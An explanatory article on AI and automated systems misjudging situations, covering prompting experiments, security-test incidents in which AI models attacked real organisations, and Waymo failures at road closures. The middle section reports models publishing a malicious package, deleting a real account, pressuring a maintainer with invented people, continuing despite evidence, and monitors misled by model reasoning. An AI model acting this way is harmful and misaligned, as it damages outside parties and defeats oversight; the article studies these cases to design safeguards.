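If a model has the knowledge, the right instructions might get the model to use it. Jo tested this with a method people use to prepare for job interviews, which asks for the situation, task, action and result, in that order. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said to drive in 17 of 20 tries, up from none. When Jo instead told the model that the user owned a Honda Civic and had parked it in the driveway, it gave only 6 correct answers.

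Writing down the task seems to have been the step that mattered. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, it is much more likely to conclude that the person should drive.

The benefit can disappear in a real product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in 100 out of 100 tries. When Jo put the instructions in the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching program, the model was right in 0 of 20 tries with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The longer prompt also included an instruction to lead with specifics, which encouraged the model to answer before it had reasoned. One reply advised walking, then correctly explained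 that the car had to be at the car wash.

Jo asked only about washing the car, so the results don't show whether the instructions made the model take the car into account or just made it answer "drive" more often. SaliTrap has the same limitation because it contains no feasible requests. Its instruction to check the conditions raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% in a fresh run to 57.4%, but the model might also have started to object to sensible plans.

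Li and colleagues tested three kinds of instruction on four models, using both versions of each CORE-100 scenario. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal down into steps. Of the 12 combinations of model and instruction, the only one to produce a statistically reliable improvement was breaking down the goal with DeepSeek R1, which raised its selectivity by 0.04. Listing the conditions lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by about the same amount, because the model began to find conditions that didn't apply.

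A fourth, counterfactual prompt worsened performance the most. It told the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable, and to consider whether its answer would still work. DeepSeek R1 detected real constraints about as often as before, but it wrongly applied absent ones 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. The model apparently answered as if the object or place were actually unavailable.

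These results do not rule out better prompts. Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 already noticed nearly all the constraints, so a prompt could do little to help them notice more. Listing the conditions also improved GPT-5.4's answers to both kinds of HOB question, with and without the constraint. The researchers can't say which of several differences between the two benchmarks explains the conflicting results.

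Stating the requirement itself was more reliable. Llama 4 Scout identified the constraint 97% of the time, up from 80%, when the question said that the couch was far too heavy to carry or, in other scenarios, included a similar fact. An irrelevant remark about the couch's fabric cover made no difference. Jo's detail about the parked Honda was relevant, but the model still had to infer why it mattered. Users can avoid some errors by stating what a task requires, but only if they have thought of the requirement themselves.

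### Newer models and better checks

Letting a model reason before it answers often helps. For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) asked consumer chatbots a version of the question in May, once in each setting. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all answered "walk" in identical words. With reasoning on, all but GPT-5.4 correctly answered "drive". Claude Opus 4.7, which sets its own amount of reasoning, was also right. Reasoning did not guarantee a correct answer, since Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in every setting. A single try per setting can easily mislead, as it did with Sonar, whose first answer was right by luck.

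All of these tests predate GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so they do not show how those models would do. Their immediate predecessors' scores on a related test suggest progress. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a set of common-sense questions that includes trick questions and situations involving space, time or social cues. In November 2025 the best model on SimpleBench's own leaderboard was Gemini 3 Pro, with 76.4%, while nine people averaged 83.7%. By September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra 83.6%, according to a copy of the leaderboard in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). Tabbit, a browser maker, could not recheck its source, but its figure of 81.9% for the earlier Claude Fable 5 matches the one Doroshenko reported in June.

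Nine people are too few for a firm comparison. More importantly, a model that has learned to answer questions as if they were tricks could score well on such questions without being selective, just as a model that always answers "drive" passes the car wash test.

The original question is now a poor test of a new model because its answer has appeared widely online. Developers can write their own pairs of questions, based on the tasks their system will handle. For a delivery assistant, one question might involve a parcel that needs a signature and the other a parcel that doesn't. The system should insist that someone be at home only for the parcel that needs a signature.

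Researchers also have to be careful when they use another model as the grader. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers from CORE-100. When its instructions described the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions without the constraint. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it made no mistakes.

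## Security tests that reached real systems: when a model misjudges its own circumstances

An AI agent can misjudge a user's errand, and it can also misjudge its own circumstances. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The developers meant the models to work in a sealed simulation, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

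The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. Developers use these exercises to measure hacking skills, so they switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The testing company Irregular supplied or ran all of these exercises. On 21 July, OpenAI reported a different kind of case, in which its models broke out of a test environment by themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the subsequent review of 141,006 test runs.

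### What the models found

The fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September. It covers four incidents. In each, Anthropic told the model it had no internet access but did not say which systems it was allowed to attack.

Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. When it found that the registry's sign-up page had protection against bots, the model wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it noted that uploading the package to the real registry would not be okay, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Its reasons were that it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the sites' security certificates and that the computers' clocks showed 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year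 was correct. Fifteen real systems, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software, then installed the package. The model took them for scripted actors in the exercise and used what it obtained from one to enter that company's database.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target, looked elsewhere, and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It described the website and its users as real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because of the similar name and because it could reach the site from the test network. It downloaded user data and deleted an account. Four separate runs attacked the same company.

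An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet it had reached was real. It found genuine security certificates, which suggested that it was, but some replies were implausibly fast for a real network. The model decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet and that neighbouring systems were targets for other contestants. It broke into one of them and stopped only when it recognised the name of a real company.

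The oldest case, from January, involves an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it entered an outside organisation's system, which it took for part of the exercise. It considered the possibility that the system was unrelated in only 1% of its reasoning steps.

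Much less is known about the other companies' models. Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta's Muse Spark exploited a vulnerability at another company after Irregular's error gave it internet access. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed. Meta promised a full account after its investigation, but didn't explain in its early statements how the model interpreted what it saw.

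Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a security test in May. As with Opus 4.7, the fictional company in the test shared its name with a real one, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports Google's security chief as saying that the model thought the sites were within the scope of the test and stopped hacking each time. Sabin adds that it stopped as soon as it realised the companies were real. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the incident because it had concluded that the model had not acted against its training and that the safety checks had worked.

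Anthropic's first verdict was also fairly mild. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew much of this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written. Google's conclusion depends on a similar claim about what Gemini thought, and Google has not published experiments like the ones that changed Anthropic's mind.

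### How much the false instruction explains

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic wrongly told its models they had no internet access. A model that accepted this would conclude that anything that looked real was part of the exercise. Such exercises also often include realistic details, so a convincing website is weak evidence on its own that a model has reached the real internet. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

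Training may have made the false instruction more persuasive. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was fake. It was right, but it had learned, or at least practised, an inference that is dangerous outside a simulation.

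All four Claude models received the same false information but used it differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, and the version of Opus 4.6 in these tests never described its surroundings as simulated. Both models misjudged what they were allowed to attack, which Anthropic had not specified.

A later case makes the instruction look even less important. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave models internet access for a security exercise in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code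 into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model reasoned that GitHub, the site that hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", but it seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the scenario. In some runs, AISI's instructions mistakenly implied that no solution existed within the rules, but models also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

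### How the models weighed the evidence

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the PyPI run on its own, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated its results as signs of the real internet after only 1% of its actions. For the research model, which had at least investigated the question, the figures were 66% and 31%.

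Part of this gap is reasonable. The copies had not seen the instruction that there was no internet access, and anyone with good reason to believe they are in a simulation should interpret a realistic page differently from someone without it. The comparison therefore exaggerates the bias, but it does show that the models could recognise the evidence.

The way Mythos 5's answers changed during the run is harder to excuse. Anthropic replayed the run up to many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged that possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. The models that kept a wrong rule in AutumnBench's small worlds ignored contradictory evidence in a similar way, but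 their mistakes had no real consequences.

One possible cause is momentum. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays. The rate fell to 40% when three of the model's own steps came between the reminder and the decision.

It is less clear whether the model's statements matched its internal state. Its answers acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that translate a network's internal activity into words. These tools produced a description like "this is real" in 44 of the 234 steps in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. But the tools' descriptions sometimes include made-up details, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence.

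### Whether knowing would have stopped them

A model that misjudges the evidence will behave well once someone corrects it, but one that disregards the consequences of being wrong will carry on. Anthropic could tell the two apart by editing the evidence in a run and letting the model continue. Researchers did something similar with the Othello network when they edited its internal board to see whether its moves would change to match.

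At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays either way. In one, it wrote that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". Poor weighing of evidence can't explain this result, because the model's stated view of the evidence changed with little effect on its actions.

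When Anthropic added a line stating that the model was connected to a live computer on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with the original upload, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated registry instead. It seems to have treated anything short of certainty that the system was real as permission to continue. Even certainty may not always be enough to stop it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in AISI's follow-up to the GitHub case, the model often continued after AISI told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Three other models launched the same attack in at most 13% of replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5.

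Opus 4.7 changed its behavior when told it lacked permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that activity was only reading. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The model had assumed it had permission without checking, and when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that nobody had.

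The research model stopped of its own accord, which makes it look the most careful of the four. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the real company, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. When it was also told it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four steps of losing its target. This result and Opus 4.6's failed attempts to quit suggest that some apparent recklessness comes from giving a model an impossible task and no acceptable way to stop.

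### When it is worth stopping to ask

At one point Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and the model said 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, the model called its 5% estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It also argued that its next step, registering an account, would do no harm in itself. That is a fair point about the account, but the size of the probability matters less than the model's answer implies.

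Suppose that an agent starts with a 1% probability that a system is real. It then sees something that appears on 80% of real systems and 8% of simulated ones, such as a working check against bots. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(real | evidence) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.99) ≈ 0.092

In 1,000 such situations, 10 would involve real systems and 990 would involve simulated ones. The evidence would appear in 8 of the real cases and about 79 of the simulated ones, so about 9% of the cases where it appears would be real.

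Now suppose that stopping to ask costs two hours of work, and that continuing on a real system would cause damage that takes 100 hours to repair. Before the evidence, the expected harm of continuing is 0.01 × 100, or one hour, so it is reasonable to go on. After the evidence, it is about nine hours and the agent should ask. In general, it should ask whenever

P(real) > cost of asking / harm if real

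which here means above 2%. Most of its questions will turn out to be unnecessary, about ten for every useful one. They are still worth it, because 87 questions take 174 hours and prevent 800 hours of damage.

If the harm would take 5,000 hours to repair, the threshold falls to 0.04%. Publishing malicious software that strangers may install is closer to this case, so the agent should ask even if it estimates the probability at 1% and sees no further evidence. Mythos 5's low estimate therefore did not justify acting without asking. The way it read the evidence would also have kept that estimate low. If an agent believes that a perfect simulation would contain the same bot check, seeing the check gives it no reason to move from 1%. Mythos 5 sometimes even took realistic details as signs of an elaborate simulation.

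The numbers are invented, and an agent would have to estimate its own. The rule also assumes there is someone to ask, but the Claude models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run.

On the morning of 11 September 2001, people could ask someone whether the emergency was real. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) recounts that an air traffic control centre in Boston telephoned the military's north-eastern air-defence sector about a hijacked aircraft and requested fighter jets. The person who answered asked whether this was real-world or an exercise, and the caller said it was neither an exercise nor a test. The question was sensible because the air-defence command had a large exercise scheduled for that day. The general in charge later told the Commission that it took about 30 seconds to adjust to the real situation.

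The staff had an advantage over the models because nobody had assured them that every call that day would be part of the exercise. One telephone call also can't establish a human baseline, but it does show how little effort a check can take when the person at the other end knows the answer.

### Suspecting a test when nobody has mentioned one

In the Irregular exercises, the developers had said that the setting was artificial. A model can also suspect, rightly or wrongly, that what looks like ordinary work is a test. A request to move money between unfamiliar accounts could be an evaluator's invention or a real customer's mistake. If the model decides that the request is a test, it may be more careful than usual because it expects to be watched, or less careful because it thinks nothing is at stake.

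Anthropic's attempts to recreate the PyPI incident in a simulation had this problem. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In a real system they might have behaved better, or they might have wrongly convinced themselves that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 had.

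By November, Claude Mythos 5.2 was doing much better on a related test. In a deliberately weakened environment, it used outside files or login details in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as low, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

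But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, likewise reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

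A developer who doesn't know how suspicion of being tested affects a model can't tell whether evaluations understate or overstate how often it will misbehave in real work. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations but only 10% of its real work, it will misbehave in about 1.4% of evaluations and about 9% of real work. If the two rates of misbehaviour were swapped, it would misbehave in 9.6% of evaluations and 1.9% of real work.

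Counting only the runs in which the model expresses no suspicion doesn't solve the problem. Few such runs remain, they may be unusual, and a model doesn't always write down what influences it.

### Safeguards that don't rely on the model's guess

Operators can make the model's belief about whether a system is real matter less by telling it which systems it may touch and that all others are off limits, real or simulated. The experiments with reminders suggest repeating this instruction close to each risky action, since stating it only once at the start can become less effective. The model also needs a working way to stop or ask for help, and a network that blocks access to all other systems even if the model is convinced those systems are fake.

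Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the models. However, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested one of its own monitors on the PyPI run, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning described a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

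Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would have been a mistake in the research model's case, because the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had written that it was causing harm. The monitor found nothing to flag in the actions alone. Developers can run a monitor both with and without the reasoning, and have a person look when either version raises an alarm.

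## Driverless cars at road closures

A driverless car approaching a closed freeway lane has only a few seconds to recognize the closure, while an agent in a security test can spend hours working out what kind of system it has reached. In November 2026, several driverless taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide.

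### The closures and the recalls

Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public a year earlier. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

The first known incidents at closures were in April 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists six events in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and sent them new software in June. The update was meant to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, give those zones more weight relative to other hazards,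 and slow a car down when it might be in one. According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

By October the cars were entering closed lanes again. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a later recall filing that reports at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software so that the cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that crews had marked off with cones.

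*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave two main reasons for its ban: three Waymo cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November, and another had tried to pass the patrol cars the next day. (The three cars in the recall filing may have been a second group, or the two accounts may give different dates for the same incident.) The ban took effect on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets the same day. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) also attributes the pause to repeated construction-zone incidents. The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

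On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned police hand signals, and Waymo had already finished the update for it. The other concerned closed lanes, and as of 30 November Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

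The June update did not solve the problem, but it may have helped. The two recall filings describe 13 incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn. Waymo expanded its service in California in August, so its cars may have come across many more closures in the autumn. Without knowing how many, nobody can tell whether the cars had become less likely to enter a closure when they came across one.

### What cones and patrol cars tell a driver

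Drivers understand that a row of cones closes the whole lane behind it, despite the gaps between the cones. They also assume there may be workers, a trench or a reversing truck further on, even if the lane looks empty.

Patrol cars can close a road without any cones. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars drive slowly from side to side across all the lanes with their lights on. This opens a gap in the traffic so that crews can work on the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of the practice before encountering it on a California freeway, but slowed down and stayed behind anyway, since an officer swerving across the lanes with lights flashing probably did not want to be passed.

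The Waymo car on Interstate 280 sped past stopped traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars. Several officers had to block it with their vehicles, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). It says police were having debris cleared, while Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* says workers were standing in the road ahead. In both accounts, the road beyond the patrol cars was clear because the police had cleared it. A system that detects only slow vehicles and open road beyond them has a good reason to overtake.

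Engineers usually divide automated driving into perception, prediction and planning, and each can go wrong at a road closure. The three roughly match the stages of situation awareness and the decision that follows.

**Perception** uses detailed maps, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It can miss a closure sign, as happened in Phoenix, according to the filing. It can also detect every cone without recognising that together they mark a boundary.

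**Prediction** estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. It might forecast a weaving patrol car's path to within a metre without showing that the weaving is an order not to pass.

The **planner** chooses a path by weighing risks, rules and progress. It might enter a lane that the system has identified as closed because it gives more weight to avoiding a slow truck in the next lane than to obeying the closure.

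According to the filing, the cars in the May incidents failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. These failures of perception and planning need different repairs, because a better cone detector would not help a car that had recognised the closure and entered it anyway.

### An order that outlasts the view of the officer

The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May. An officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo found its system did not reliably follow an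 instruction while the person who gave it was out of sight.

The car's perception had been correct at first. But a human driver knows that an order to stop remains in force until the officer withdraws it, even if a van passes. The car needed to keep the order in its internal model of the situation even when nothing in view indicated it.

Waymo's cars have made a similar mistake with school buses. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing where drivers cannot see them. In September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations by Waymo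 cars, at least five of them after the company said it had fixed the software. In one, a student was still in the road. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix in November 2026, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after the supposed fix.

The most serious misreading of this kind involved Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran into her. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and did not register that she was under the car. Moving out of traffic is often sensible after a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would have had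 good reason not to move. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### How the cars compare with human drivers

Despite these failures, the cars have a very good overall record. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

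| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

At the human rate, the cars would have been in about 1,023 injury crashes. They were in about 182, whoever was at fault.

To build the baseline, Waymo's researchers take police crash records for the counties where the company operates and divide the number of passenger vehicles in crashes by the miles such vehicles drove. They then give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. Finally, they raise the human injury rate, because people do not report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police:

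corrected rate = reported rate / (1 − 0.32)

This correction raises the baseline by almost half. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. The serious-injury and airbag figures do not use this kind of correction. The airbag figure also addresses the possible objection that a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure, since airbags can deploy in an empty car or in the other vehicle.

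An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, also found a large difference. It compared Waymo's cars with human drivers on crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The study covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, and Austin was the only one of its four cities where Waymo's rate was higher than people's, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The researchers could not compare Waymo with its competitors because no other major robotaxi operator publishes its driverless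 mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

Both comparisons use ordinary human drivers, including those who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. This is the right baseline for estimating how a city's crash rate would change if Waymo's cars replaced typical drivers, but it does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that beating the average driver is too low a standard. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

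For road closures, the comparison has two more important gaps. Its human baseline excludes freeways, and the comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car. Even if all 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes had happened on city streets, they would therefore not have changed the 82% figure.

### Safer on average, worse in some places

People and driverless cars tend to fail for different reasons. Many human crashes happen in familiar situations, when a driver who knows what to do is tired, drunk, distracted or in a hurry. These causes don't apply to software. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human baseline, and a moment's inattention there is often enough to cause a crash. But software can misread an unusual scene even when it is working as designed.

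Unusual scenes are rare, so they barely affect the average crash rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one mile in 10,000 runs through a closure. People crash 4 times per million miles on ordinary roads and 40 times per million at closures. A driverless car crashes 0.7 times per million miles on ordinary roads and 400 times per million at closures. Over 100 million miles, people would have about 400 crashes and the driverless car about 74. The car would be more than 80% safer overall, but a road worker at a closure would have good reason to prefer human drivers. Nobody has measured the real rates at closures, and people also drive into work zones, sometimes with fatal results.

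Another difference is that every car in a fleet runs much the same software. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly. The seven Waymo cars that entered closed lanes in one day probably did so because of a shared error. An unusual layout on one freeway can therefore cause a series of incidents before anyone intervenes.

Human help is also harder to use on a freeway. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff about a confusing scene, but delays matter much more at high speed, as the journalist Andrew Hawkins points out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). If an answer takes three seconds, a car going 70 miles per hour will travel nearly 100 metres in that time, possibly past the first cones, so it needs to slow down before it asks.

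### Putting another driver into a real crash

Crash rates cannot show whether a particular crash would have happened with a different driver. To study that, companies reconstruct real crashes in a simulator and rerun them with one driver replaced. The method is close to Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals. Investigators infer the vehicles' speeds and paths from the evidence (abduction), change who is driving (action), and calculate the new outcome with the road and the other vehicle's initial motion kept the same (prediction).

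In 2021, Waymo researchers led by John Scanlon published a study that simulated 72 fatal crashes that took place in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They ran 91 simulations, each with Waymo's software in place of one driver. In 52, the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, for example by running a red light, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind and the outcome did not change. TechYes (2023) summarised the result as nearly eliminating deaths.

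The perfect score in the first group is less impressive than it sounds, since software that stops at red lights will not cause a crash by running one. The second group is a better test of skill, but it doesn't show whether a good human driver would have done as well.

Waymo therefore developed NIEON, a model of an idealised human driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The model estimates when such a person would start to react and how hard they would brake or swerve. In a 2022 study of 16 of the fatal crashes, the ideal driver avoided 62.5% and Waymo's software avoided 75%, a difference of only two crashes. The ideal driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and the software reduced it by 93%. Few people drive like the model for a whole journey, so it is a much higher standard than the average driver.

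The answer also depends on when the replacement driver takes over. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school. The car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. Waymo estimated that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14, assuming the human was also going 17 to begin with. Someone who had noticed the school and the parked cars might already have slowed to 10, and might have stopped in time. Waymo's estimate can be used to judge the car's reactions, but not whether it was going too fast for the place.

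A larger limitation comes from how researchers choose the crashes. Reconstructing crashes that people had can estimate

P(no crash with the software | crash with a human driver)

but a full comparison also needs

P(crash with the software | no crash with a human driver)

There was no crash to reconstruct when human drivers saw the cones and stayed in their lane. The software could therefore score very well on a collection of reconstructed human crashes without ever being tested on the mistake that led to the ban.

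### Generating the rare events

Engineers can look for such mistakes by testing the driving software in invented scenes. In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive environments. Waymo's model produces matching camera images and lidar measurements, so the driving software can respond to them much as it would on the road. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words for the model to generate. Waymo's example scenes included a tornado and an elephant.

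The model can also replay a recorded drive with a different action, such as the car going ahead where it actually gave way. Older simulators that rebuild a scene from recorded images have trouble when the car takes a very different path, because they need views that its cameras never captured. A generative model can fill in those views, but they are partly guesswork. The replay shows one plausible version of the alternative, which may leave out a hidden pedestrian or an oncoming car.

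When simulating a road closure, realistic cones are probably easier to produce than realistic police behavior. The simulated patrol cars have to move across to block a car that tries to pass, as officers would. If they stay in their lanes, the driving software may learn that it can overtake them. In the tests described earlier, video generators sometimes produced convincing pictures of the wrong physical outcome, and simulated people could similarly respond in the wrong way. Engineers can check for this by recreating closures that the cars have already met and comparing the simulated outcomes with the real ones.

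They also have to think of the scene to simulate, and they may not think to ask for a slightly unusual row of cones, even though the simulator can generate an elephant on the road. Waymo had this simulator before the incidents of April, May and the autumn. Those incidents don't show that it failed, because the company may not have simulated those layouts, or may have found other faults and fixed them.

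A good set of tests would use pairs of scenes, like the paired questions about the car wash. In one scene, patrol cars weave across the freeway with their lights on, and the driverless car should stay behind them. In the other, a patrol car drives slowly in the right-hand lane with its lights off, and the driverless car may overtake it. In another pair, the car should keep out of a lane behind a row of cones but not brake for cones stacked on a truck. Without the second scene in each pair, software that brakes whenever it detects a cone would pass, even though sudden braking on a freeway is also dangerous.

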